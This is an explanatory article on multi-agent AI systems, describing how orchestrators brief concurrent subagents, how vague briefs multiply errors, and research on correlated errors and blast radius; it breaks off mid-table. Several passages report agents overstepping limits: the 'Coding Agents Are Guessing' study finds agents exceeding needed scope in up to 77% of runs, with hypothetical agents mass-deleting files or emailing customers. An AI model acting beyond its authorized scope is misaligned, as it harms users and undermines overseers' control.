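# Concurrent subagents in AI systems: how vague instructions multiply errors, and what limits the damage

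## What happens when an AI system splits one request among several agents?

A multi-agent AI system is software in which several instances of a language model work on one request, each with its own view of the task. Many products that look like a single assistant now work this way. When someone asks for a market survey or a new feature in a program, one instance divides the job, starts others to do the parts at the same time, and combines their results. This can get more done than one model working alone, but any gap in the instructions reaches several agents at once, and all of them may act before anyone notices it.

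A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when it works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. The model writes a request to run a search, open a file or send a message (a *tool call*), software called the *harness* runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. The harness also supplies the model's *context window*, the text the model can take into account at one time, which has a maximum length in tokens (words or fragments of words). Two agents with different text in their context windows can interpret the same job differently.

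An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. The agents it starts are *subagents*. Each usually gets its own context window and a *brief*, the written instruction for its part. Starting several subagents or tool calls at once is a *fan-out*, a term also used for the number started. The *join* is when the orchestrator collects the results. *Blast radius* means everything that one wrong decision can damage before someone notices and stops it. If a subagent only reads web pages, a wrong decision can produce a bad paragraph and waste some searches. A subagent that can delete files has a larger blast radius, and if ten of them act on the same wrong assumption, the damage adds up.

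Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for companies, lists three situations in which several agents consistently outperform one: irrelevant material is crowding the context window, parts of the work can run in parallel, or different parts need different tools and instructions. In its example of crowding, a customer-support agent has to look up an order while diagnosing a fault. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history to the agent's context window, whereas a subagent could read the history and pass on only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. The guide is fairly discouraging about using several agents in other situations. Anthropic has seen teams spend months on elaborate multi-agent designs, only to find that better instructions to a single agent worked equally well.

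### One request through Anthropic's Research system

The best-documented example is the Research feature of Anthropic's assistant Claude, which the company describes in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A user might ask Claude for a list of companies that were building AI agents in 2025.

The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, first plans an approach and saves the plan to a memory outside the context window, because the harness truncates the window beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. It then writes a brief for each subagent, which should contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Anthropic settled on this list after trying much shorter briefs, including one about "the semiconductor shortage" that led subagents to research different years and two of them to duplicate each other's work.

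Next, the orchestrator starts three to five subagents in parallel. Each one searches, evaluates the results, adjusts its next query and returns its findings. The orchestrator combines these and decides whether it has enough information. If not, it can start more subagents or change its strategy. Once it has enough, a separate agent goes through the documents and the draft to add citations, and the user receives the finished report.

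The number of subagents depends on rules that Anthropic wrote into the prompts. Simple fact-finding gets one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison gets two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can get more than ten subagents. Early versions without such rules sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question.

In the 2025 version, the orchestrator waited for each set of subagents to finish before continuing. Anthropic chose this because it simplifies coordination, but acknowledged that the orchestrator could not steer a running subagent, the subagents could not coordinate with one another, and a single slow search could hold up everything. A subagent that had misread its instructions would therefore complete its search, and the orchestrator could not discover the mistake until the whole set had finished.

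On an internal Anthropic evaluation, a system with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is presumably a relative gain, which would mean nearly double the score, but Anthropic published neither score. Its example was a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find the answer. This task suits parallel work unusually well because each company's board can be looked up separately.

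The gain required many more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many. The multi-agent system therefore used nearly 4 times as many as the single agent, which is towards the lower end of the 3 to 10 times that Anthropic's guide for companies gives for equivalent tasks.

It is hard to tell how much of the 90.2% came from dividing the work well and how much from using more tokens. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. It does not mention a single agent allowed the same number of tokens in its account of the 90.2%. But a single agent has only one context window, so separate windows may make the extra token use possible. These results are all for 2025 models on broad searches,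 which suit parallel agents. Anthropic thought at the time that most coding tasks had fewer parts that could truly run in parallel, and that agents were not yet good at delegating to one another in real time.

### Parallel tool calls and concurrent subagents

An agent can do several things at once without starting a second agent. One reply from the model may contain several tool calls, which the harness runs in parallel. The same agent still makes all the decisions, and it sees all the results before its next step. But it has to choose every call in the batch before any result exists, so no call can build on another's result.

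Suppose a user asks an assistant to cancel "next Friday's" meetings. The assistant picks a date and issues four cancellations in one reply. If the first result shows that it picked the wrong week, the other three cancellations have already been issued. If the assistant had issued them one at a time, it could have stopped after the first.

Suppose an orchestrator gives each of four subagents one colleague's calendar and repeats the phrase "next Friday" in every brief. Each subagent has to decide which date the phrase means, and two of them may choose different Fridays. Each then makes further choices based on its reading, such as which colleagues to notify and what to tell them. Nobody compares the readings until the join, unless the subagents can talk to each other.

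The two mechanisms often occur together. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starting a subagent is itself a tool call, to a tool named Agent. The Research system works in parallel at both levels. It runs three to five subagents, each using three or more tools in parallel, so at its peak it makes at least 9 to 15 simultaneous calls. Anthropic reports that using both kinds of parallelism cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries.

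### Who decides on the fan-out

In older multi-agent systems, developers decided in advance how many subagents there would be, what each would do, how they would communicate and where they would wait for each other. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, call this static concurrency. In dynamic concurrency, the orchestrator decides during the run whether to start subagents, when, and with what instructions. They study three coding agents that work dynamically: OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code, and Kimi Code from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

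Vague instructions are easier to catch in a fixed workflow, where a person can write the briefs once and every run reuses them, so testers have a fair chance of finding a bad one. A dynamic orchestrator writes new briefs for each request. Testing can show that it usually writes good ones, but it may still give an agent a bad brief that no person has read.

Claude Code also has a mode between the two, called a dynamic workflow. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, Claude writes a JavaScript program for the task that determines which agent runs next. Intermediate results stay in the program's variables instead of filling the orchestrator's context window. Depending on the permission settings, the user can read the program before approving it, and can save it for reuse. The drawback is that the user can't give input during the run, except to answer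 permission prompts. Anyone who wants to approve one stage before the next begins has to run each stage as a separate workflow.

The products also differ in how readily they delegate. In June 2026, Codex started subagents only at the user's explicit request, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. By September, OpenAI's Codex documentation had added requests in a project's instruction files as a second trigger. Claude Code decides when to delegate by matching the request against short descriptions of the available subagents. With a setting called ultracode, Claude plans a workflow for every substantive task in the session. In Kimi Code, the user can switch on a swarm mode. The orchestrator may then explore briefly but must then launch a batch of subagents, according to *Mental model* in the unofficial Kimi CLI AgentSwarm Visual Course.

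### How three coding products start, wait and collect

A subagent usually starts with little context. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* states that a Claude Code subagent does not see the user's conversation with the orchestrator or the files the orchestrator has already read. It receives a brief written by Claude, the project's standing instruction files, and a snapshot of the state of the code. Two built-in types, for exploring code and for planning, do not receive the instruction files. Anthropic advises users to repeat any standing rule these subagents need, such as an order to ignore a certain directory, when asking Claude to delegate. The exception is a *fork*, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation.

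Claude Code also does not give ordinary subagents the tool for asking the user questions. Kimi Code has a similar restriction. According to Moonshot AI's documentation, a subagent receives a task description, works in isolation and returns its conclusions without communicating with the user. So a subagent whose instructions are ambiguous cannot directly ask the person who made the request. It can choose an interpretation or return to the orchestrator with the ambiguity unresolved.

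Codex starts subagents one assignment at a time, and the orchestrator gets control back immediately, which allows a very early start. In runs that used subagents, Li and colleagues found that the first one began after a median of 4.0% of the run in Codex, compared with 22.1% in Claude Code and 26.0% in Kimi Code. Starting early reduces waiting, but Codex can then write a brief before it has fully planned the rest of the task. Results come back one by one, and the orchestrator can resume work as each arrives, but it waits for all the results it requested before giving the user a final answer.

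Claude Code runs ordinary subagents in the background by default, and the orchestrator receives each result as a notification in a later turn. In workflows, a command named `parallel()` instead starts a set of agents and waits for all of them. If one fails permanently, the run continues with an empty value in its place. The sample program in Anthropic's documentation removes these empty values before returning the list, so if three agents failed in an audit of 200 files, the list would contain 197 results and no record of the other three. An experimental batch feature that OpenAI documented for Codex in June made such failures easier to see. It gave each subagent one row of a spreadsheet and recorded an error in the row of any subagent that exited without reporting.

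Kimi Code's AgentSwarm tool launches a batch of subagents from one shared template, filling in a different item for each, so a flaw in the template's wording goes into every brief. The orchestrator waits for the entire batch to finish and then receives a single ordered report.

Li and colleagues trace a Kimi Code run that shows what can go wrong when an orchestrator waits for its subagents' results. The task was to rebuild seqtk, a command-line program for processing biological sequences, within 40 minutes. The orchestrator wrote the common code and, 17.5 minutes in, assigned 22 commands to 20 subagents. It then waited for the whole batch, assuming that each subagent could run for up to two hours, far longer than the time left. Two subagents reported back before the deadline cut off the other 18, and the orchestrator never reached its planned integration and final tests. Five of the 18 had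 already written source files that it could have checked. The resulting program passed 92 of 440 tests. Every subagent had a clear brief, so the fault lay in how the orchestrator waited.

### Limits on fan-out

Published figures for these products' subagent limits conflict, mostly because the limits change within months and different products have similar names. The table gives the default limits, with the documentation date where there is one.

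| Product | Documentation | Subagents at once | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary subagents | November 2026 | 20 | Three layers of nesting; no cap on the total |
| Claude Code, workflows | October 2026 | 16 | 1,000 agents per run |
| Codex | June 2026 | 6 | One layer of nesting |
| Codex | September 2026 | Codex chooses, unless the user sets a number | No nesting setting listed |
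| OpenAI's Agents API | October 2026 | 6, not counting the orchestrator | – |
| Kimi Code, AgentSwarm | Unofficial | Optional cap | 128 subagents per batch |
| Kimi Agent Swarm, hosted service | Undated | 300 | – |

Nesting means subagents start their own subagents. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a third-party guide, reported a limit of five levels in June 2026, but Anthropic's documentation now gives three. The figure of 300 for Kimi comes from Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* and applies to a hosted service, which is separate from Kimi Code, the tool programmers run on their own machines. The seqtk run gives some support to the unofficial figures for Kimi Code. According to the Kimi CLI AgentSwarm Visual Course's *SubagentBatch & disk state*, the tool starts five subagents immediately and one more every 700 milliseconds. At that rate, 20 subagents would take 10.5 seconds to start,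 and Li and colleagues observed all 20 starting within 11 seconds.

Claude Code's limit of 20 concurrent subagents does not apply when ultracode is on. It also never blocks forks that the user starts, and resuming a finished subagent takes up a slot without any check. More importantly, it limits only how many subagents run at once, not how many run in total. On the hardest tasks of LoopsBench, a test of sustained software development, Li and colleagues counted an average of about 134 subagents per task in Claude Code, with an average peak of about 25 at once. (That peak is above the documented default of 16 for workflows, so either the limit has changed or the count included agents still waiting to start.) A cap on concurrency slows the spread of a misreading, but over a long run the misreading can still reach any number of subagents.

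The number of agents grows faster when subagents can start their own subagents. If every agent starts five, one layer has 5 subagents and three layers have 155 in total. OpenAI warned in June that raising the nesting limit in Codex could turn broad instructions to delegate into repeated fan-out, and that the cap on simultaneous subagents would not remove the cost or the unpredictability.

### Three routes for errors

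An orchestrator can pass errors to its subagents through the briefs it writes. It may misunderstand the user and repeat the misunderstanding in a brief, or it may understand the user but leave something out. Anthropic's guide reports that context is lost at each handoff, so an agent that writes tests, for instance, does not know why the agent that wrote the code made the choices it did. In one experiment with separate agents for planning, implementing, testing and reviewing, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

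Errors also reach the orchestrator through subagents' results. The orchestrator usually receives a summary without the searches and commands behind it, so a wrong finding stated confidently looks much like a right one. Anthropic suggests that subagents save long outputs as files and send the orchestrator only a reference, which preserves more detail but doesn't correct mistakes.

The remaining route between agents is through the files and systems they share. In OpenAI's Agents API, a service for building agents, the orchestrator and all its subagents work in one filesystem, with no separate copy for each subagent. Claude Code's agent teams, a feature distinct from its subagents, go further, with teammates that share a task list and message each other directly, according to Anthropic's documentation. The Research system of 2025 had little of this, because its subagents mostly read and could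 not coordinate with one another. Coding agents also write to files, and OpenAI's Codex documentation advises users to begin with parallel tasks that mainly involve reading, because agents that edit code at the same time can create conflicts. The orchestrator has a chance to check briefs and results because they pass through it, but a change to a shared file can reach other subagents without the orchestrator seeing it.

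## How does a vague instruction multiply once several agents act on it?

When Anthropic's early Research system used the brief "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. All three searches fit the brief, which didn't specify which period the user cared about or how to divide the work, so each subagent decided both on its own.

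A single agent might also have misread the ambiguous period, but it would have chosen only one and had little reason to run the same searches twice. Splitting the job therefore kept the risk of a wrong choice and added the risks of conflicting choices and repeated searches.

### Four results of a vague brief

Duplicated work is usually the mildest result. If the subagents only read web pages, it wastes tokens and time. It does more harm when they write to the same program. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observed in *CooperBench* that some pairs of coding agents built the same function twice and overwrote details of each other's versions.

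Vague briefs can also leave gaps, because each subagent may assume that another is covering a topic. For example, the three searches that Anthropic describes seem to have skipped the years between 2021 and 2025. A gap is harder to notice than a duplicate because it produces no output. To find a gap, the orchestrator has to compare the results with a list of what it wanted, which it could have included in the briefs.

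Subagents can also make incompatible choices that would each be fine alone. In one CooperBench run, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines, so their edits didn't conflict. The combined program still failed because they had never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

Finally, every subagent may misread the brief in the same way. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, includes instructions to "clear" notifications, which could mean archiving, deleting, publishing or resolving them. Suppose ten subagents each receive one team's notifications and all take "clear" to mean "delete". The orchestrator then gets ten matching reports, so checking them for disagreement would not reveal the misreading.

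An instruction that omits the target, the scope or the purpose can lead to any of these results. What the orchestrator sees when it combines the subagents' work depends mostly on whether they filled in the missing part the same way.

### Ten agents and one open point

Suppose, for illustration, that an orchestrator gives ten subagents a brief with one ambiguous point, and each subagent has a 90% chance of reading it correctly. If the readings are independent, the probability that all ten are correct is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the readings are identical because the same things influence every subagent, all ten are correct 90% of the time and all wrong the other 10%.

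| Outcome | Independent readings | Identical readings |
|---|---|---|
| All ten correct | 35% | 90% |
| One or two wrong | 58% | 0% |
| Three to nine wrong | 7% | 0% |
| All ten wrong | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Expected number wrong | 1 | 1 |

The expected number of wrong subagents is 1 in both cases, so a developer who measures only the average error rate can't tell them apart.

Which case is worse depends on how the results are combined. If the subagents are writing ten parts of one program, a single part built on the wrong assumption may break the program, so identical readings are much better, with a failure rate of 10% instead of 65%. But if all ten are answering the same question as a check on each other, identical readings are much worse, because a majority vote can't correct an error they all share, though it would correct almost all independent ones.

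Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) prove a general version of this in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*. In their simplest example, two beliefs are each wrong 20% of the time. If one error is enough to spoil the result, it is spoiled 36% of the time when the errors are independent and 20% of the time when they are fully shared. If it takes both errors to spoil the result, the rates are 4% and 20%.

They also measured how often copies of one model are wrong together, using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions for interpreting hints, and the models had to infer which from a transcript of the opening rounds. Claude Opus 5.5 misidentified the convention for 11% of the players who had received a hint. Three copies of it were all wrong about the same player 9% of the time, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors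 were independent. For the weaker GPT-5.4-mini, the error rate was 32%, and all three copies were wrong together 16% of the time. Opus's error rate was therefore about a third of GPT-5.4-mini's, but its joint error rate was more than half of GPT-5.4-mini's.

When a player had received no hint, the transcript contained no evidence about that player's convention, and the copies tended to fall back on the same default. Opus 5.5 chose the convention listed first in the prompt in 89% of these cases. At maximum reasoning effort, it used 13 times as many tokens per answer and still chose the first option 69% of the time. The extra reasoning did not change its accuracy on players who had received a hint. Mixing four Claude models cut the joint error rate slightly, from 9.0% to 7.5%. These results are consistent with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that errors are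 more strongly correlated between individually accurate models and between models from the same developer.

Inferring a convention in a card game is only loosely similar to reading a brief, and every copy saw the same text. Subagents that work on different files or websites may find different clues. The semiconductor subagents, presumably copies of one model, did diverge. Still, if an orchestrator repeats an unclear phrase in ten briefs for copies of one model, the outcome is probably closer to the identical column than one would expect from ten agents.

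Agents whose work has to fit together can also fail more often than they would if their errors were independent. In a small CooperBench experiment with 46 tasks, Khatua and colleagues found that success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent succeeded independently about 83% of the time, which matches the two-agent result, three agents would succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. Interference between agents is a likely reason for the extra failures, since two agents form only one pair that can conflict, while four form six.

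### Dividing work and multiplying actions

In many jobs, the orchestrator divides a fixed amount of work, so using ten agents instead of one doesn't increase the expected number of errors. Suppose the task is to update 200 files, and each agent has a 10% chance of misreading the request and getting all its files wrong. A single agent would get an expected 20 files wrong. Ten agents with 20 files each would also get an expected 20 wrong in total, whether their errors are independent or identical.

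Suppose the user asks for customers to be told about a delay, and the briefs don't specify who should email them. Ten subagents, each investigating the delay in its own region, all email the full list of 200 customers, so 2,000 emails go out instead of 200. The vague briefs multiplied the actions even though no subagent misunderstood what a customer is or what the delay was.

Li and colleagues ran the same tasks with subagents switched on and off, and found that switching them on used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens. On RepoZero, where tasks involve rebuilding existing code in another programming language, subagents raised Claude Code's average number of shell calls (commands run on the computer) from 23 to 232. On SWE-bench Verified, where each task is to fix one issue in an existing program, the average only rose from 19 to 21. So on some jobs, a misreading gets about ten times as many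 chances to turn into a command. This doesn't necessarily cause ten times the damage, because a call that reads a file or runs a test usually does no harm.

A missing instruction can also make a subagent repeat actions. According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), early briefs for one system's exploring subagent had no clear stop conditions, and the subagent read the same files over and over. The system's developers fixed this by stating when to stop.

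### What sets the blast radius

Even when the orchestrator only divides the work, fan-out affects how much damage is done before anyone can step in. A rough formula for the number of wrong actions is

wrong actions ≈ agents that misread × actions per minute × minutes before someone stops them.

Suppose a job involves deleting thousands of old files, each agent deletes six files a minute, and the user notices a mistake after five minutes. A single agent that has misread the request deletes 30 files in that time, while ten agents that share the misreading delete 300. If each agent has a 10% chance of misreading the request, the expected number of wrong deletions is 3 for one agent and 30 for ten, whether the ten interpret the request independently or identically. If nobody ever intervened, one agent would eventually do as much damage as ten. Splitting the job increases the damage because ten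 agents delete more files before the user notices the mistake.

The delay matters even after someone has noticed. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, set up a smart home in which a planning agent supplied a schedule containing one bad entry. An assistant that answered users' requests and controlled a lamp read this schedule. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then the bad entry had affected 15 of 81 tasks and the assistant had carried out 7 wrong lamp commands, with 13 more still to come. When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, rejecting the schedule was enough to prevent every wrong command. When it came late, rejecting the schedule stopped none of the remaining 13, because the assistant's memory already contained the error. (This was a planted fault in the data, not a vague instruction, but the timing problem is the same.)

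An agent's permissions limit how much damage one mistake can do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines blast radius as what one mistake can reach before it needs a new authorization decision. By that definition, blast radius depends on the agent's passwords, file access and network connections, and a warning in the prompt removes none of them. But permissions can also be too tight. The same work cites one organisation's account of a year of using agents, in which overly narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information, while broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences.

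The number of things an agent affects can be a poor guide to the damage it does. An agent that edits one shared configuration file may do more harm than one that edits fifty private notes. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for judging risky actions, scores the number of things affected separately from how much other systems and people depend on them.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how often agents exceeded the necessary scope on 69 kinds of task in running and updating software. With underspecified requests, they did so in at most 38% of runs when the task was to change one bounded object, such as a branch or a build file. The figure was 60% for systems that control deployment and traffic, and 77% for infrastructure and monitoring, where a change to one setting can affect everything connected to it.

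The agents weren't more careful when more was at stake. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request's wording suggested a contained, low-impact setting, and in 64.0% when it suggested a shared or production one. Most were small models, and Ji and colleagues had turned off all requests for confirmation, so the rates may not carry over to stronger models in supervised use. Still, the results suggest that developers shouldn't count on an agent's own caution to limit the damage.

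The last factor, irreversibility, determines how much of the damage remains. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats expected harm as roughly the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times the blast radius. Severity includes reversibility, which the paper defines as the probability of detecting the harm times the probability of repairing it once detected. A backup therefore gives little protection against a deletion that nobody notices until the backup has expired.

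The same work gives the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the risk per step. With h at 0.1%, this is 9.5% for 100 steps and 18.1% for 200. (The work describes the effect of doubling T as more than proportional, but the formula gives slightly less than double.) Ten agents that each take 20 steps before anyone reviews their work also take 200 steps in total, but the formula assumes that the risks are independent.

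### The Specification Gap experiment

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) directly tested how much worse agents perform with a vague brief than with a detailed one, by giving them the same programming tasks at four levels of detail.

Each of the 51 tasks was to write a Python class, which bundles stored data with the functions that use it, called methods. A special method called the constructor sets up the data. The most detailed instructions described each method, named the data structures to use, and included worked examples. The next level dropped the examples. The level below that made the descriptions vague, so that "add to the job_listings list" became "Publish positions". The least detailed instructions gave only the names of the methods and their inputs.

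In the single-agent condition, one agent wrote the whole class and could see the constructor. In the split condition, two agents wrote alternating methods without seeing the constructor or communicating. Chacón Sartori also told one to store collections as lists and the other to store them as dictionaries, which look up each item by a key. A program then pasted their methods together. The score was the average share of tests that the class passed. All the agents in the main experiment were Claude Sonnet 4.

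| Detail in the brief | One agent | Two agents | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions and examples | 88.6% | 58.2% | 30 |
| Full descriptions | 77.8% | 43.0% | 35 |
| Vague descriptions | 66.0% | 36.5% | 30 |
| Names and inputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% | 31 |

In one task, two agents each wrote half of a class for storing students' grades, given only the methods' names and inputs. One agent stored the students, courses and scores as lists, and the other used dictionaries. Each agent's methods made sense on their own, but the combined class passed none of the 31 tests, because code that appends an item to a list crashes when given a dictionary.

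With fully detailed instructions, the two agents beat the single agent on 13.7% of tasks, apparently because one of the habits happened to match what the tests required.

### Hidden information or coordination?

The comparison in the table isn't quite fair, because the single agent could see the constructor and the two agents couldn't. Part of the gap might come from this hidden information and not from the split. Chacón Sartori therefore ran 50 tasks in all four combinations. Averaged over the levels of detail, the scores were:

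| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

Hiding the constructor lowered a single agent's score by 11 points and a pair's by 15. Splitting the work between two agents lowered the score by 16 points with the constructor visible and 20 with it hidden. The paper's headline figures, 16 points for coordination and 11 for hidden information, are the smaller of each pair and add up to only 27 of the 31 points lost when the work is split and the constructor is hidden. The other 4 come from the two problems occurring together, probably because agents that can't see the data structures have to guess them, and their guesses can conflict.

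Chacón Sartori concludes that coordination is the larger problem and that the planted habits don't explain it, since the penalty remained when both agents could see the constructor. I don't think the second conclusion follows from this design, because the agents in that condition were still instructed to prefer lists and dictionaries.

 

The experiment shows that opposed habits do damage even when both agents can see the right data structure. It didn't test a pair of agents without those habits, so it can't show how large the penalty would be for an ordinary pair.

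The habits are plausible in some settings, since developers do reuse old prompts and agents from different teams may have conflicting conventions. But an orchestrator usually starts copies of one model with similar standing instructions, and those copies would often choose the same data structure without being told to. The main experiment probably also widened the gap by running the two agents at a setting that makes their output more varied and the single agent at the most predictable one. The merging step probably widened it too, because the design used a program that only pastes text together, while an orchestrator can run the combined code and fix mismatches.

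### Did the merging agent repair the work or redo it?

Chacón Sartori also tested what it takes to recover from a bad split. On 53 tasks, two agents with opposed habits each wrote half of a class from names and inputs only. A third agent then had to combine the halves into a class that worked. Some merging agents got the same bare brief as the first two, and others got the full descriptions and examples. Half of each group also got a list of conflicts from a program that compares the structure of the two halves.

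| What the merging agent received | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Bare brief | 52.7% |
| Bare brief and conflict report | 52.7% |
| Full brief | 88.9% |
| Full brief and conflict report | 82.3% |

Adding the conflict reports to the bare brief didn't improve the score, and the score was 6.6 points lower when they were added to the full brief. The reports were fairly good. In the main experiment, when the agents had only names and inputs, 97% of the tasks that the program flagged went on to fail. But if one agent used a list and the other a dictionary, the merging agent couldn't tell from the report which one the user wanted. On the grades task, the merging agent passed 14 of 31 tests with the bare brief, 2 when the conflict report was added to that brief, and 30 with the full brief alone.

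*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar result with newer models. When one agent changed an interface that another agent's code relied on, detecting the conflict afterwards scored zero, the same as having no coordination. Planning the order of the work in advance solved the problem every time on the strongest models tested.

The merging agent may have simply written the class again, so its score of 88.9% with the full brief doesn't prove that a good brief can rescue badly divided work. A single agent working from scratch scored 88.3%. With the bare brief, the merging agent scored 52.7%, close to the single agent's 55.8% in the main experiment. One would expect these scores if the two halves contributed almost nothing. Testing a merging agent with the brief but without the halves would have settled the question, but the study didn't do this.

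Pasting the halves together scored 0% in the recovery experiment and 24.6% in the main one, an unexplained difference given that both used the bare brief and the same opposed habits. Any claim about how much the merging agents recovered depends on this score, but the comparison between them doesn't.

If the merging agent did rewrite the class, the practical lesson is narrower. One agent with a full brief works well when the job is small enough, so splitting this one was a waste. If the job were too large for one agent, the merging agent couldn't rewrite everything.

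### Does vagueness amplify the cost of splitting?

The Specification Gap results can support three different answers, depending on the measure.

In percentage points, a vaguer brief hurt the pair about as much as the single agent. From the fullest brief to the barest, the single agent lost 32.8 points and the pair lost 33.6. The gap between them stayed near 31 points at all four levels. A statistical test found no significant change in the gap (p = 0.074), but with 51 tasks this is weak evidence that the gap is constant.

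Measured as a ratio of success rates, the pair fell further behind the single agent when the brief was vague. The pair's success rate was 0.66 times the single agent's with the fullest brief and 0.44 times with the barest.

The effect reverses when measured as a ratio of failure rates. The pair failed 3.7 times as many tests as the single agent when both had the fullest brief, but only 1.7 times as many when both had the barest, mainly because the single agent was also failing many tests with so little instruction.

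Percentage points are probably the most useful measure for someone deciding whether to split a particular job, because they show how many extra failures to expect. On that measure, vagueness and splitting each add failures, and their combined effect is roughly the sum of the two, so "amplify" is too strong a word.

The replication with Claude Haiku 4.5 complicates this a little. Its gap grew from 25.5 points with the fullest brief to 38.8 without the worked examples, then shrank to 29.8 with the barest brief. Removing the examples lowered a single Haiku agent's score by 11 points and a pair's by 24. The averages varied by less than 2 points across three runs, so the increase after removing the examples looks like real amplification, at least for that model and these habits. An example showing the stored data may matter much more to two agents who must agree on its format than to one agent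 who can already see it.

### Newer models without planted habits

No one appears to have repeated the four-level experiment on newer models. The closest test is by Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. They gave agents pairs of programming requests that affect the same code, without planting any habits. They varied which agent saw which request, but not how detailed each request was.

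In "complementary" tasks, the two pieces of code have to share an interface, for instance when one function returns data that the other uses. In "contradictory" tasks, both requests change the same code in ways that clash unless someone designs a joint solution. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the following success rates on 85 tasks:

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
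| Orchestrator with both requests, delegating each to a subagent | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, each with both requests and able to exchange messages | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents, each unaware of the other | 16% | 57% |

So the gap didn't depend on planted habits or on 2025 models. In 53% of the failures on complementary tasks, the two pieces of code merged cleanly but didn't match on a name, a function's inputs or the shape of the data. Chacón Sartori's agents went wrong on the same kinds of choices.

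For Opus 4.8, however, the results suggest that most of the loss came from what the agents didn't know rather than from poor coordination. On contradictory tasks, two unaware agents scored 46 points below a single agent. Showing each agent the other's request, giving them a way to talk and telling them to solve both problems together recovered 40 of those points, at 2.7 times the single agent's token cost. On complementary tasks, the same changes recovered 26 of 29 points. Recovery was less complete for the six combinations of coding tool and open-weight model that Mediratta and colleagues also tested, which averaged 60% with one agent, 19% with two unaware agents and 48% with both requests shared.

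The orchestrator's result is encouraging for products that use one. The orchestrator had both requests, so it could write briefs that fit together. With Opus 4.8, it came within 4 points of a single agent on contradictory tasks and within 9 on complementary ones. It may also have run the two subagents one after the other, which helps on its own. Two agents taking turns on the same code scored 54% and 77%. With the open-weight models, the orchestrator trailed a single agent by about 13 points on both kinds of task.

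These percentages don't measure how often parallel agents clash in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks that would fail without coordination. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) compared such constructed tasks with real ones. On tasks built around functions from Django, a widely used web framework, combining two agents' work caused new failures in 97% of runs. On 417 pairs of changes that Django's developers had merged, it did so in 1 of 834 runs. Those changes had already passed human review, which may have removed most of the clashes, so the true rate for unreviewed parallel work could lie almost anywhere between the two.

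## Which omissions do most damage, and does asking first help?

The Specification Gap experiment varied how much detail a brief contained, but not which kind of detail it left out. The kind matters because some omissions stop an agent from finishing its work, while others let it finish but do something the user did not want.

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the details of a task into three kinds. The *goal* is the result the user wants, including what counts as finished. The *context* is what the agent needs to know to produce that result, such as which files, people or data sources to use. The *constraints* are limits on how the agent may work, such as what it must not open or change and what needs approval. Each kind can be *missing* or *ambiguous*, meaning that its wording fits several readings.

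One task is to count the lines in a text file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the user asks for "a suitable summary" of the file. In the version with a missing goal, the user gives the file's location and some access restrictions but never asks for anything. The table shows this task and one example for each of the other two kinds.

| Gap | Fully specified | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
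| Goal (line count) | Count the lines and submit the number | Pick a suitable summary of the file | Gives the file's location only |
| Context (sales report) | Use only the authoritative source; submit in this format | Use the available sources to find the right context | No guidance on choosing a source or on how to submit |
| Constraint (meeting times) | Do not open protected profiles or validation packets | Decide whether the profile is needed; avoid clearly secret material | Use any profile or validation material that seems useful |

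The same words can be clear to one agent and unclear to another. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, point out that underspecification depends on the information available to the reader, while ambiguity is a property of the language. An orchestrator that has read the whole conversation may know which file "the old report" means. If it copies the phrase into a brief for a subagent that hasn't seen the conversation, the subagent lacks that context because the orchestrator left it out, not because the user did.

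### How each gap changed the outcome

AM-Bench has 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or reporting on access logs, each in one fully specified version and six versions with a gap. Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for 20,160 runs in all. They recorded whether the agent completed the task and whether it complied with the constraints, and counted a run as successful only if the agent did both. They judged every run against the fully specified version, including details they had withheld from the agent.

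| Version | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Tokens (thousands) | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
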